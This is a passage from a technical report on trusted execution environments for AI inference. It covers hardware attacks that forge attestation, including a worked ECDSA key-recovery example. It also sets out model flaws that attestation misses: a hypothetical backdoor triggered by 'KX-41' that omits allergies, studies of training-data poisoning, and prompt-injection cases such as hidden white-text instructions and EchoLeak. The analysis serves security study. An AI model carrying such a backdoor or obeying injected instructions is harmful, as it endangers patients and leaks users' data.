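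One of the paper's main examples, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, is a partial exception to the rule of distrusting the cloud's software, because customers still rely on a hypervisor that Amazon wrote. The enclave gets its attestation document from that hypervisor. A flaw in the hypervisor, or a stolen signing key, could defeat the isolation or allow forged attestations.

The table shows where each source puts the main components and dangers.

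| Source | Operating system | Hypervisor | Physical access | Side channels | Application code | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Distrusted | Distrusted | Distrusted outside the processor package | Excluded | Assumed buggy but not malicious | No AI model |
| Stoica and colleagues | Distrusted | Distrusted | Not specified for SGX | Not specified | Trusted | Attacks on it are a separate topic |
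| Lee and colleagues | Distrusted | Distrusted | SGX assumed to protect memory | Known ones assumed fixed in hardware | Trusted | Secret to protect |
| Confidential Computing Consortium | Distrusted | Distrusted | Basic attacks in scope, sophisticated ones out | Assumes none is exploitable | Protected from alteration | No separate category |
| Apache Teaclave | Distrusted | Distrusted | Most hardware distrusted | Out of scope | Supplier distrusted with the user's data | Supplier distrusted with the user's data |
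| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | Distrusted | Distrusted, but some products rely on it | Listed as a risk | Listed as a risk | Open to audit; flaws listed as a risk | Secret to protect |

The sources agree almost completely that the operating system and hypervisor should not be trusted. They disagree most about physical access and side channels, where the assumptions depend on what a particular chip can resist. None proposes that the TEE check what the model does. The survey by Duy and colleagues also excludes attacks that make a machine-learning service give wrong results.

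### The customer chose the program

The oldest reason for trusting the program is that it belongs to the customer. A customer who writes or selects a program can test it on their own machines, fix it, or stop using it. A TEE is meant to keep the program from becoming less trustworthy when it moves to a rented machine.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a framework that helps to test this reason. A person has an intention, such as wanting their car to stop at stop signs, and someone turns it into a program that turns inputs into outputs. The person may doubt that the program matches the intention, that it received the right inputs, or that the output came from that program and those inputs. A TEE can provide strong evidence about the last of these. Allen and colleagues describe the guarantee as applying to a "correctly constructed" program, so something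 other than the TEE has to ensure that the program matches the intention.

Customers who write their own programs are responsible for that match. But when a doctor wants a summary of a patient's letter, an AI laboratory has trained the model, a provider has chosen the serving software, and perhaps a hospital has signed the contract. The doctor can refuse to use a server whose measurement isn't on an approved list, but that choice is informed only if someone the doctor trusts has examined the model behind the measurement.

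The first reason therefore holds for a laboratory that runs its own model on a rented server, but not for most of the people who use that model.

### Identity is easier to check than behaviour

A second reason is that chips are limited in what they can check. A chip can compare two hashes, or check whether an enclave owns a page of memory, in a tiny fraction of a second. Both checks have exact answers and require no information about the program's purpose. The chip can't tell a harmful summary from a helpful one this way, because the same circuits multiply the same kinds of numbers to produce both.

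A hash identifies a program's exact bytes, not its behaviour. Two programs can do the same thing and have different hashes because one contains an extra comment or timestamp. To judge behaviour, the chip would need a procedure for deciding whether any given program has some property, such as never leaking the patient's letter.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, rules out such a procedure. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

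The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually finishes or runs forever. Suppose someone claims to have a checker that always determines whether a program will print the patient's letter. Take any program P and build a new program that does two things:

1. Run P and discard anything it prints.
2. Print the patient's letter.

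The new program prints the letter only if P finishes. If the checker worked, its verdict on the new program would reveal whether P finishes, for any P. Turing proved this impossible, so the checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem rules out one method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about particular programs. In 2009, the developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel, proved that about 8,700 lines of C code followed a formal specification, given certain assumptions about the hardware and other components. A TEE could attest the hash of a program with such a proof, and a user could then rely on both the attestation and the proof. The theorem applies equally to chips, software and people following a fixed procedure, so it doesn't show a weakness specific to hardware.

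The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a neural network that takes an input of limited length and always stops, because someone could in principle try every possible input. In practice there are far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> different prompts of 100 tokens. The theorem becomes more relevant when a model works in a loop with other programs and has no fixed limit on its memory or running time.

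The lack of a specification is a more serious obstacle to verifying AI models than Rice's theorem. The developers of seL4 could write down what each kernel function should do, but nobody has written a complete definition of an accurate and harmless summary, or of what counts as an image containing a stop sign. Developers use machine learning for such tasks largely because they can't write the rules by hand. Even if a computer were fast enough to try every prompt, testing the model would still require a way to tell which answers were wrong.

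### A small trusted base

Security engineers also prefer a small trusted computing base because it is easier to examine thoroughly. Stoica and colleagues recommended putting as little of an AI system's code as possible inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries the enclave needs.

This is a good reason to exclude the host's operating system, but Haven shows how hard it is to apply this reasoning consistently. Its code for checking the host's replies was 23,095 lines long, which a team could review, but the library operating system beside it had millions of lines.

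Putting a model inside a TEE makes the trusted base much larger. The files for Haven's library operating system took up 209 MB, while a seven-billion-weight model takes up 14 GB, about 67 times as much. Programmers can delete an unused library, but they have to keep the model inside the TEE if the TEE is to protect it. Reviewers also have no source code from which to learn what each weight is for. Designers exclude the host to keep the trusted base small, but this provides no evidence that the model is safe.

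### The evidence against the host

The designers had good reasons to worry about the host, and those reasons have grown stronger. Stoica and colleagues observed in 2017 that, two decades earlier, most applications ran on one operating system on a single server behind the organisation's firewall. By 2017, AI applications ran on many rented servers, using hypervisors or containers and separate systems for storage, logging and data processing. A flaw in any of these could expose the application.

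Moore reported break-ins at three inference providers in November 2026, which show that the danger is real for AI in particular. In *Dragos*, Cornelißen (2026) adds that resellers between the customer and the provider also read prompts, and some prompts reached companies that should not have seen them.

A TEE could have prevented some of this if customers had encrypted their prompts so that only the TEE could decrypt them. A reseller would have forwarded ciphertext, and an intruder who controlled only the host would have found nothing readable in the model's protected memory. An intruder inside the serving software, like the one at NEAR AI, could still have read prompts.

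Most other kinds of assurance also depend on protection from the host. Suppose a laboratory tests a model and adds a guardrail, a separate program that blocks some inputs or outputs. On an ordinary server, a hostile administrator can replace the model or turn off the guardrail, and the test results then no longer describe the system the user is talking to.

Another advantage of a narrow threat model is that researchers can disprove the security claims based on it. AMD promised that SEV-SNP would protect a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, and Schlüter and Shinde showed how to break that protection. A promise of "trustworthy AI" would give researchers much less to test.

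### How a model differs from a database

The first problem with the old assumption is that models are harder to understand than ordinary software. Programmers write a database's rules, and when it returns a wrong result, they can usually trace the error to particular lines of code. A model's weights instead come from training, which adjusts them over many examples. The laboratory knows the training procedure and may know the data, but it usually can't identify the weights responsible for a particular mistake or explain what they do in other situations.

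A language model also takes instructions from the text it reads. Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a form that expected a name. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives the doctor's request and the patient's letter as one sequence of tokens and has to infer which parts are instructions, so a sentence in the letter can change what the model does.

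The person who wrote that sentence in the letter doesn't fit well into TEE threat models, which classify attackers by the machinery they control, such as the operating system or the memory bus. The letter's author controls none of it. An honest doctor submits the text through the approved channel, and the host delivers it intact. The measurement stays the same because the loaded program hasn't changed.

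The model may also come from someone the user has reason to distrust. A user might download weights from an unknown publisher or rent a model from a competitor. The TEE would protect that model from the host as thoroughly as it would any other.

Confidentiality can make a bad model harder to notice. On an ordinary server, the provider can read prompts and replies and might see that a model has started to follow hidden instructions. If the user encrypts everything to the TEE, the content can be monitored only inside the TEE or on the user's own device.

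These objections mean that a user needs separate evidence about the model, but they don't make the host any more trustworthy. ANSSI similarly concludes that the technology in general is "not sufficient on its own to secure an entire system".

### Isolation runs one way

A TEE protects a program from all other software on the machine, however privileged, but it does not confine the program. Baumann and colleagues called this kind of protection shielded execution and described it as essentially the inverse of sandboxing, which confines a program to protect the rest of the machine.

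SGX keeps ordinary software out of an enclave's memory, but code in the enclave can read and write the memory of the application around it, as far as the operating system's page tables allow. The host can limit the enclave with the same tools it uses for any other application, but the enclave adds no limits of its own.

Haven therefore used two barriers so that the cloud company and the customer did not have to trust each other. The customer's program ran in an enclave, which protected it from the host. The enclave sat inside a restricted container called a picoprocess, which protected the host from the program by blocking normal access to the operating system and allowing only a short list of requests.

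A provider that suspects a model of causing harm can switch off the TEE even though it can't look inside, because the host can still refuse to run the program. Finer control is difficult. Suppose the model can send emails on the doctor's behalf. The host can block all connections except those to the hospital's mail server, but if the program encrypts its messages, the host can't tell a proper referral from one that sends the patient's records to the wrong person. Haven left communication with the outside world under the application's control. Anyone who wants to restrict what the model sends has to do so before the program encrypts it.

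### Limits of hardware and choices of problem

Only some of these reasons describe things that hardware can't do. No chip, however fast or secure, has a general way to judge whether a program's behaviour is good. Rice's theorem limits every automatic checker, and the lack of a specification for good behaviour is as much a problem for a human reviewer as for a machine. Evidence about a model's behaviour has to come from testing or studying that model.

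Engineers treated the customer's program as trusted because of the problem they chose to solve. This assumption suited companies moving their own databases, and it let engineers build something useful without first defining good software. AI papers kept the assumption even after the customer, the model's owner and the user had become different people. Those papers could have listed the model as a possible attacker, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic did with the model's owner.

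Isolating in only one direction was also a choice. Hardware and operating systems can restrict a program's access to memory, files and networks regardless of the program's purpose, and Haven's container did so in 2014. Later researchers applied the same idea inside the enclave. Ryoan, which Duy and colleagues describe, confines data-processing code that the user doesn't trust, to stop it from leaking the user's data.

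## Attacks that break the hardware's own guarantee

A TEE can keep the host out only if the chip works as designed, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around the chip's protections. Some attacks need only control of the host's software. Chip makers promise protection against these and usually patch the flaws. Other attacks need a device on the wires between the processor and memory, and Intel and AMD exclude these from their promises. Researchers have used both kinds to produce false attestation reports that pass a remote user's checks.

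*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) described an early attack that needed only software. To save time, Intel processors sometimes used data before they had finished checking whether the program was allowed to read it. They then discarded the result, but traces in the cache, the processor's fast internal memory, revealed the data. The original SGX's counter tree didn't prevent this, because data inside the processor is unencrypted. The researchers read the key that Intel's quoting enclave uses to sign SGX reports, and could then sign a report for any program. Intel changed the processor's internal code to clear the cache when an enclave exits, and issued new attestation keys to patched machines.

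### Listening to the memory bus

The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The interposer captures only ciphertext, but current servers use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext each time.

WireTap, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed on 30 September 2025, uses an interposer that reads memory traffic without altering it. According to Intel, the team used it to build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plaintexts. The target was again the key that signs SGX reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack costs under $1,000 and takes under 45 minutes. Intel's verification software accepted the team's forged reports. The researchers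 used one to join a blockchain's test network and received a secret that the network gives only to machines that pass attestation.

The dictionary reveals the signing key because of how the signature method, ECDSA, works. For each signature, the program draws a fresh secret number k and computes

s = k<sup>−1</sup>(z + rd) mod n

where d is the private key, z is the hash of the message, n is a public constant, and r is a number computed from k. "Mod n" means keeping only the remainder after division by n, and k<sup>−1</sup> is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to find the private key:

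d = r<sup>−1</sup>(sk − z) mod n

For example, with n = 13, let d = 5, k = 7, r = 4 and z = 1, which gives s = 3. An attacker who knows k computes 3 × 7 − 1 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 13. The inverse of 4 is 10, because 4 × 10 = 40 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying that remainder of 7 by 10 gives 70, which leaves a remainder of 5, the private key. The same calculation works for real keys, which have hundreds of bits.

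Chuang, Seto and colleagues show in *TEE.fail* how an attacker can learn k. The program reads k a few bits at a time and uses each group to choose an entry from a table. The attacker learns those bits by matching the entry's ciphertext to the dictionary. The team needed to watch only one signature.

TEE.fail, disclosed on 28 October 2025, extended WireTap to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Chuang and colleagues built their setup from second-hand equipment for under $1,000, although earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes, in an account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in the forum post.

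This time, the team extracted the key that certifies a machine's signing keys. They could then certify keys of their own and sign SGX or TDX reports on any computer, with no TEE running. The machine they took the key from had all of Intel's patches, so the reports carried Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". An attacker with such a key can fill a report with an approved measurement, the user's nonce and the attacker's own public key. The report then passes every check described earlier unless Intel has revoked the machine's certificate.

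The attack also undermined GPU protections, although the team didn't break a GPU. Working with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX, Chuang and colleagues paired a forged TDX report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. They then ran a language-model chat interface without any protection while passing both checks. A doctor using such a service would send the patient's letter to a machine whose operator could read it. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the researchers said they could "even provide you with incorrect output".

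Better protection for Intel's signing enclaves wouldn't be enough, because the team also took a private key directly from an application's enclave, and signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it only stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext through the processor. The program used OpenSSL, a common encryption library written so that its running time doesn't reveal its keys, but this didn't help because the interposer compares encrypted values.

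### Changing what memory returns

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampers with DDR4 memory rather than only observing it. KU Leuven says the attack's interposer costs less than 50 euros and needs limited physical access to the motherboard. The same group's earlier attack, BadRAM (2024), made two addresses point to the same memory location. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, including checks at startup. The new interposer behaves normally until startup ends and only then redirects addresses (Keysight, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt protected memory or put back old ciphertext. On SGX, this let the researchers read and change any enclave's memory. The attack also affects SEV-SNP.

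DDR5 sends commands differently, which makes this redirection impractical. DDRop, which researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, drops writes instead. The interposer corrupts the write command, so the memory module discards it. The interposer also blocks the module's error signal, which would otherwise alert the processor.

If the interposer dropped every update to a customer's count, the program meant to stop at a thousand answers would keep answering indefinitely. The counter tree in the original SGX would have detected the missing updates.

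The parts for one DDRop device cost $159, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, excluding research and assembly. Someone must visit the server once to install it, which takes minutes. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, but can do everything else remotely. The attack works against TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR5.

The most serious results were on TDX. When the hypervisor supplies memory for a new page table, Intel's TDX module first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the memory still holds ciphertext that the attacker prepared in advance. That ciphertext decrypts into page-table entries of the attacker's choice, which let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any location in the server's memory.

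The team used this access in two ways. First, they turned on debug mode in a victim's virtual machine, which let the hypervisor copy its memory in readable form. The debug setting is encrypted with the victim's key, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. If attempts are independent, at least one of five would succeed about 97% of the time. The team then restored the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation looked normal. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the team showed this only in TDX's default mode, which doesn't use cryptographic integrity tags.

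The second method works even with the tags. The attacker starts a virtual machine containing any software and replaces its recorded measurement with that of an approved program. This record is encrypted with the attacking machine's own key, so the attacker can choose what to write. The TDX module then puts the false measurement in a valid report. A laboratory's key service that relied on this report would release the key to the model's weights. The attacker hasn't stolen a signing key, so there is none to revoke, although a verifier could still reject that server.

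### Attacks that need only privileged software

AMD and Intel promise to keep out a hostile hypervisor. In November 2026, researchers disclosed two attacks that broke this promise on AMD's SEV-SNP.

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, attacks AMD's reverse map table, which records who owns each memory page, while the security processor is setting it up at startup. The attacker changes the chip's internal routing so that some of the security processor's writes go to a device the attacker controls. The team used a graphics card, which could return the written values if the security processor read them back to check. Startup finished without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, was never set up.

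The hypervisor could then change the table. The researchers turned on debug mode in a confidential virtual machine, then read and wrote its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on.

The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the attacks require control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. The researchers modified the BIOS for their tests, which AMD's threat model assumes an attacker can do. They tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135, and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be vulnerable.

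*SKYFALL*, from ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data without changing it. An AMD processor finds data quickly in its cache by guessing the location from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so an attacker can choose one that makes the processor briefly use someone else's data. The processor discards the wrong guess, but the guess's effect on timing reveals the data. The team found that a hypervisor can leave part of a virtual machine's saved state in the cache by making the machine fail to start.

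The researchers recovered register contents and a disk-encryption key this way. To get the key, they changed the test machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead use an existing technique to run the virtual machine step by step until the key appears. SKYFALL doesn't alter the program or its output directly, but if the registers held the private key for a doctor's connection, the host could use that key to forge a reply.

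AMD has issued security firmware to patch Mior and processor microcode to patch SKYFALL, both dated 12 August 2026. Server makers were due to receive the related platform firmware in November for SKYFALL and December for Mior. Customers get that firmware from their server maker, so some machines will stay vulnerable for a while even though the details are public.

Several other software-only attacks have broken SEV-SNP. AMD accepted that the attack in *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) was within its threat model. The researchers reported it in September 2025 and published it in May 2026. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) broke SEV-SNP's integrity through a different part of the processor, the circuit that tracks a program's temporary storage.

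*Staleus*, an attack related to Mior, doesn't apply to Intel's TDX because TDX doesn't rely on a separate security processor in the same way. However, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel's November 2026 patches covered critical flaws in TDX software.

The table numbers the integrity questions as in the first section: whether the right code loaded (1), whether anyone altered its memory (2), whether that memory is current (3), and whether the output came from that program (5).

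| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Products affected | Questions that fail | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Software on the machine | None | Original SGX | 1 and 5 | Patch and new keys |
| WireTap | Memory bus and operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX with DDR4 | 1 and 5 | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Memory bus and host software | Under €50 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | 2 and 3 | Out of scope; Intel suggests integrity tags |
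| TEE.fail | Memory bus and operating system | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5; NVIDIA attestation indirectly | 1 and 5 | Out of scope |
| DDRop | One visit, hypervisor and BIOS | $159 in parts | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | 3; also 1 and 2 on TDX | Both vendors had already excluded physical replay |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | A graphics card or similar | SEV-SNP | 1 and 2 | Patches |
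| SKYFALL | Hypervisor | None | SEV-SNP | None directly; leaks data | Patches |

### The dispute over physical access

Intel argues that it never promised to stop an interposer. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cites the limits it published in 2021 and says it won't assign a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. It took the same position on TEE.fail. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which credits several of the Battering RAM researchers, AMD likewise declines to offer a fix because the attack is outside its published threat model.

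Schneier replies that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues likewise argue that customers buy confidential computing for protection from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers. They add that someone could insert an interposer through the supply chain, or that a government could compel a provider to give it access.

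Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, takes a different view. In remarks quoted in the forum post, she calls removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model, because no security layer has ever been unbreakable. She sees the purpose as making "compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". A large cloud company also has a strong reason not to order its staff to steal from customers, since one whistleblower could destroy the business.

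Intel is right about what its technical documents say, but customers rarely read them and are more likely to see broad assurances like Cohere's, which include no exception for a technician with an interposer. Companies that advertise a TEE as protection from the provider should state this exception.

How much the exception matters depends on who runs the server. The intruders Dragos found had broken into inference providers over the internet, so an interposer would be of little use to them. Large data centres also have guards and cameras. But some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, including one in its owner's home, where the person the TEE is supposed to keep out has unlimited time alone with the hardware.

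Even if a customer's own provider has good security, an attacker can still combine a signing key stolen elsewhere with the diversion attacks described earlier. If a laboratory's key service accepts any genuine Intel chip, the laboratory depends on the physical security of every such chip in the world.

### What patches and location checks can restore

After a software attack, a patch can restore the guarantee only if the doctor's laptop or the laboratory's key service refuses servers whose attested firmware is out of date. Patches can't replace the memory encryption built into existing chips. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update couldn't change it, and they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

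Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against attacks such as Battering RAM, but this is only a partial defence. The mode's integrity tags don't hide repeated ciphertext, so they wouldn't stop an interposer that only records memory traffic, and DDRop can still forge a measurement when the mode is on. TEE.fail warns that software defences, such as adding random data to sensitive blocks, are likely to have high overhead.

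The main defence against interposers is therefore to keep people away from the servers. According to the forum post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric access control and six layers of physical security, and an interposer attack there would involve several people and be hard to hide. DDRop makes this somewhat less reassuring, because the attacker needs only one short visit.

A remote user also needs evidence that the server is in such a building, which attestation normally doesn't provide. According to the forum post, a TDX report from Google's cloud carries no Google signature, and someone could run Google's published firmware on their own server and get a report that looks the same. Microsoft does sign evidence that a virtual machine is running in Azure, but outsiders can't match the Microsoft software inside that virtual machine to its published source code.

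Intel has proposed a standard solution called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular chip. The chip's attestation includes an identifier that the user can compare with the statement. Resetting the machine changes the identifier, so reports forged under the old one no longer match. Intel had not yet released the tools for this when the forum post appeared. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter option, in which users accept only listed processors known to be in secure places. Some blockchain projects were already introducing location checks and such lists.

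These checks help against a thief who uses a key taken from a server in a garage. They don't help if the cloud company's own technician installs the interposer, because the server is in the approved building. The user must therefore trust the company's physical security again, although not its hypervisor or its ordinary administrators. For a hospital choosing a large cloud provider, this is still much better than trusting everyone who can log in, but it isn't enough for someone who believes the provider itself may attack them.

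A user can protect integrity without trusting any single operator by sending the same request to several, since one honest operator will return a different answer if the others cheat. Comparing answers is harder with language models, because honest operators can also give different answers. Using several operators also weakens confidentiality, because each additional one could leak the prompt.

### Attestation depends on cryptography

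Attestation also depends on signatures that attackers can't forge. Intel and AMD sign their reports with ECDSA, and AMD's root and intermediate keys use RSA. Anyone checking a report can get the chip's public key. If someone found a fast way to calculate the private key from it, they could forge reports without an interposer or any access to a server.

The consequences of a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method would depend on the method, and some weaknesses might not affect TEEs at all. A weakness in ECDSA or RSA could allow forged reports or certificates. A weakness in a hash function could let two different programs share a measurement. A weakness in the method that sets up an encrypted connection could expose prompts even if attestation still worked.

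According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel announced in October 2026 that it would concentrate on TDX and add post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. It will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. If someone breaks the signature methods behind attestation, servers already in use will need a new method, and those whose firmware can't provide one will have to be replaced.

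## Model flaws that a valid attestation does not reveal

A model could still give a harmful answer even if chip makers fixed every flaw described in the previous section and no attacker could forge an attestation report or get into protected memory. It might have learned something bad in training, an input might mislead it, or the software around it might contain a bug. None of these changes the hashes and signatures that the user checks.

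### A backdoored model passes every check

Suppose an AI laboratory trains a model to summarise medical letters, and someone plants a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to its training data. In each example, the letter contains the trigger "KX-41", a reference code, and the summary leaves out the patient's drug allergies. The model learns to leave out allergies when a letter contains that code. The laboratory tests the model on 2,000 letters, none with the code, finds the summaries accurate, and approves it. A doctor then uses the model through a TEE.

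| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The laboratory hashes the weights, publishes the hash and encrypts the weights | None yet | The hash identifies the backdoored weights |
| 2. The provider starts the loader in a TEE | The key service compares the loader's measurement with its approved list | They match, and the service releases the key |
| 3. The loader decrypts the weights | The loader hashes them and compares the result with the published hash | They match |
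| 4. The doctor's laptop asks for a report | The laptop checks the signature, nonce, public key, measurement and weights' hash | All are correct |
| 5. The doctor sends a letter marked KX-41 | The TEE checks that nobody altered the message | The letter is intact |
| 6. The model writes a summary that omits a penicillin allergy | Freivalds' test, if the system uses it | The arithmetic is correct |
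| 7. The TEE encrypts the summary and returns it | The laptop checks that it came from the attested TEE | The summary is authentic |

The service passes all five integrity questions about outside interference but fails the sixth, whether the model behaves well. The poisoning introduced the backdoor before the laboratory computed the hash, so the hash covers the backdoored model.

The checks would even delay a repair. If the provider found the backdoor and retrained the model to remove it, the repaired weights would have a different hash, so the loader and the laptop would reject them until the laboratory approved the new version.

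### Flaws that enter through training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to plant a backdoor, as researchers had assumed. If so, the attack would become less practical as models grew, because larger models train on more data. The project involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

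In one study, researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. To create a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they added poisoned documents to the training data. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It didn't work with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

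Gibberish is easy to notice and does limited damage, so the team also tried a more dangerous backdoor. They fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The results don't cover models with hundreds of billions of weights, but they give no reason to expect that size alone protects a model.

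Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a laboratory can miss a backdoor even if it tests each batch of data before using it, because some poisoned data has little effect until it is combined with clean data.

In the main experiment, researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German words, and a second copy of Qwen3-8B trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't. Training on the first 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the mixture required still produced no German.

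The effect also appeared with other kinds of data:

| Poisoned data | Trigger | Behaviour measured | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Outdated names for birds | The name Michael | Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on simple tasks | A prompt asking the model only to pass the grading script | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
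| Handwritten digits labelled as 7 | A white patch in one corner | Other digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael) always appear together, so training could link German to either one. It tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary conversation doesn't contain that task. The clean lists contain the task without any link to German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their simplified model gives the share of the behaviour that passes to the new model as

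L = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q n<sub>c</sub>))

where n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. Training also tends to keep a model close to its original state. This has the same effect as adding a examples with only the task and c examples with only the trigger, none of which shows the behaviour.

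With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 76%. Adding unrelated data (q = 0) instead leaves L at about 3%.

The formula doesn't explain every result, since one model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples. The language experiments also used only two small models and poison that the researchers made themselves. Even so, the experiments are good reason for a laboratory to test the finished model as well as each batch of data.

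A poisoned model passes the integrity check because the right weights loaded. It still causes harm because those weights were already poisoned when the laboratory approved them.

### Flaws that enter through the input

An attacker can also alter the model's input without changing the model. The altered stop sign described earlier is one such input, known as an adversarial example.

A simple image classifier shows how small changes add up. It multiplies each number x<sub>i</sub> in the image by a weight w<sub>i</sub> and adds the results:

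s = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>d</sub>x<sub>d</sub>

Suppose a positive score means "yield sign". The attacker raises x<sub>i</sub> by a tiny amount ε wherever w<sub>i</sub> is positive and lowers it by ε wherever w<sub>i</sub> is negative. Together, these changes raise the score by ε(|w<sub>1</sub>| + … + |w<sub>d</sub>|). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights average 0.01 in size and the attacker changes each number by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, the score rises by about 5.9. A score of −3 becomes +2.9, although a person would see no difference in the image. Neural networks aren't this simple, but an attacker who has the weights can calculate whether to raise or lower each number in much the same way.

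Language models are open to a cruder attack called prompt injection, in which text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines the indirect form as one in which the instructions are in content that an AI agent retrieves, such as a document or web page. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as searching files or sending messages. The patient's letter might contain an instruction in white text to look up other patients' records and include them in a web link. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites a real case, the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which allowed an attacker to extract data this way without the user doing anything.

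Models have become fairly resistant to prompt injection, but the remaining failures matter because attackers can keep trying. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in its tests and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one in 35 indirect attacks therefore succeeded. If an agent read 100 documents that each contained an indirect attack, and each attack had that same independent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time.

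*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, covers a public contest held in November 2026 in which people tried to make 24 models misbehave. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates don't isolate prompt injection, because Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules. In an earlier contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded, or about 3.4%.

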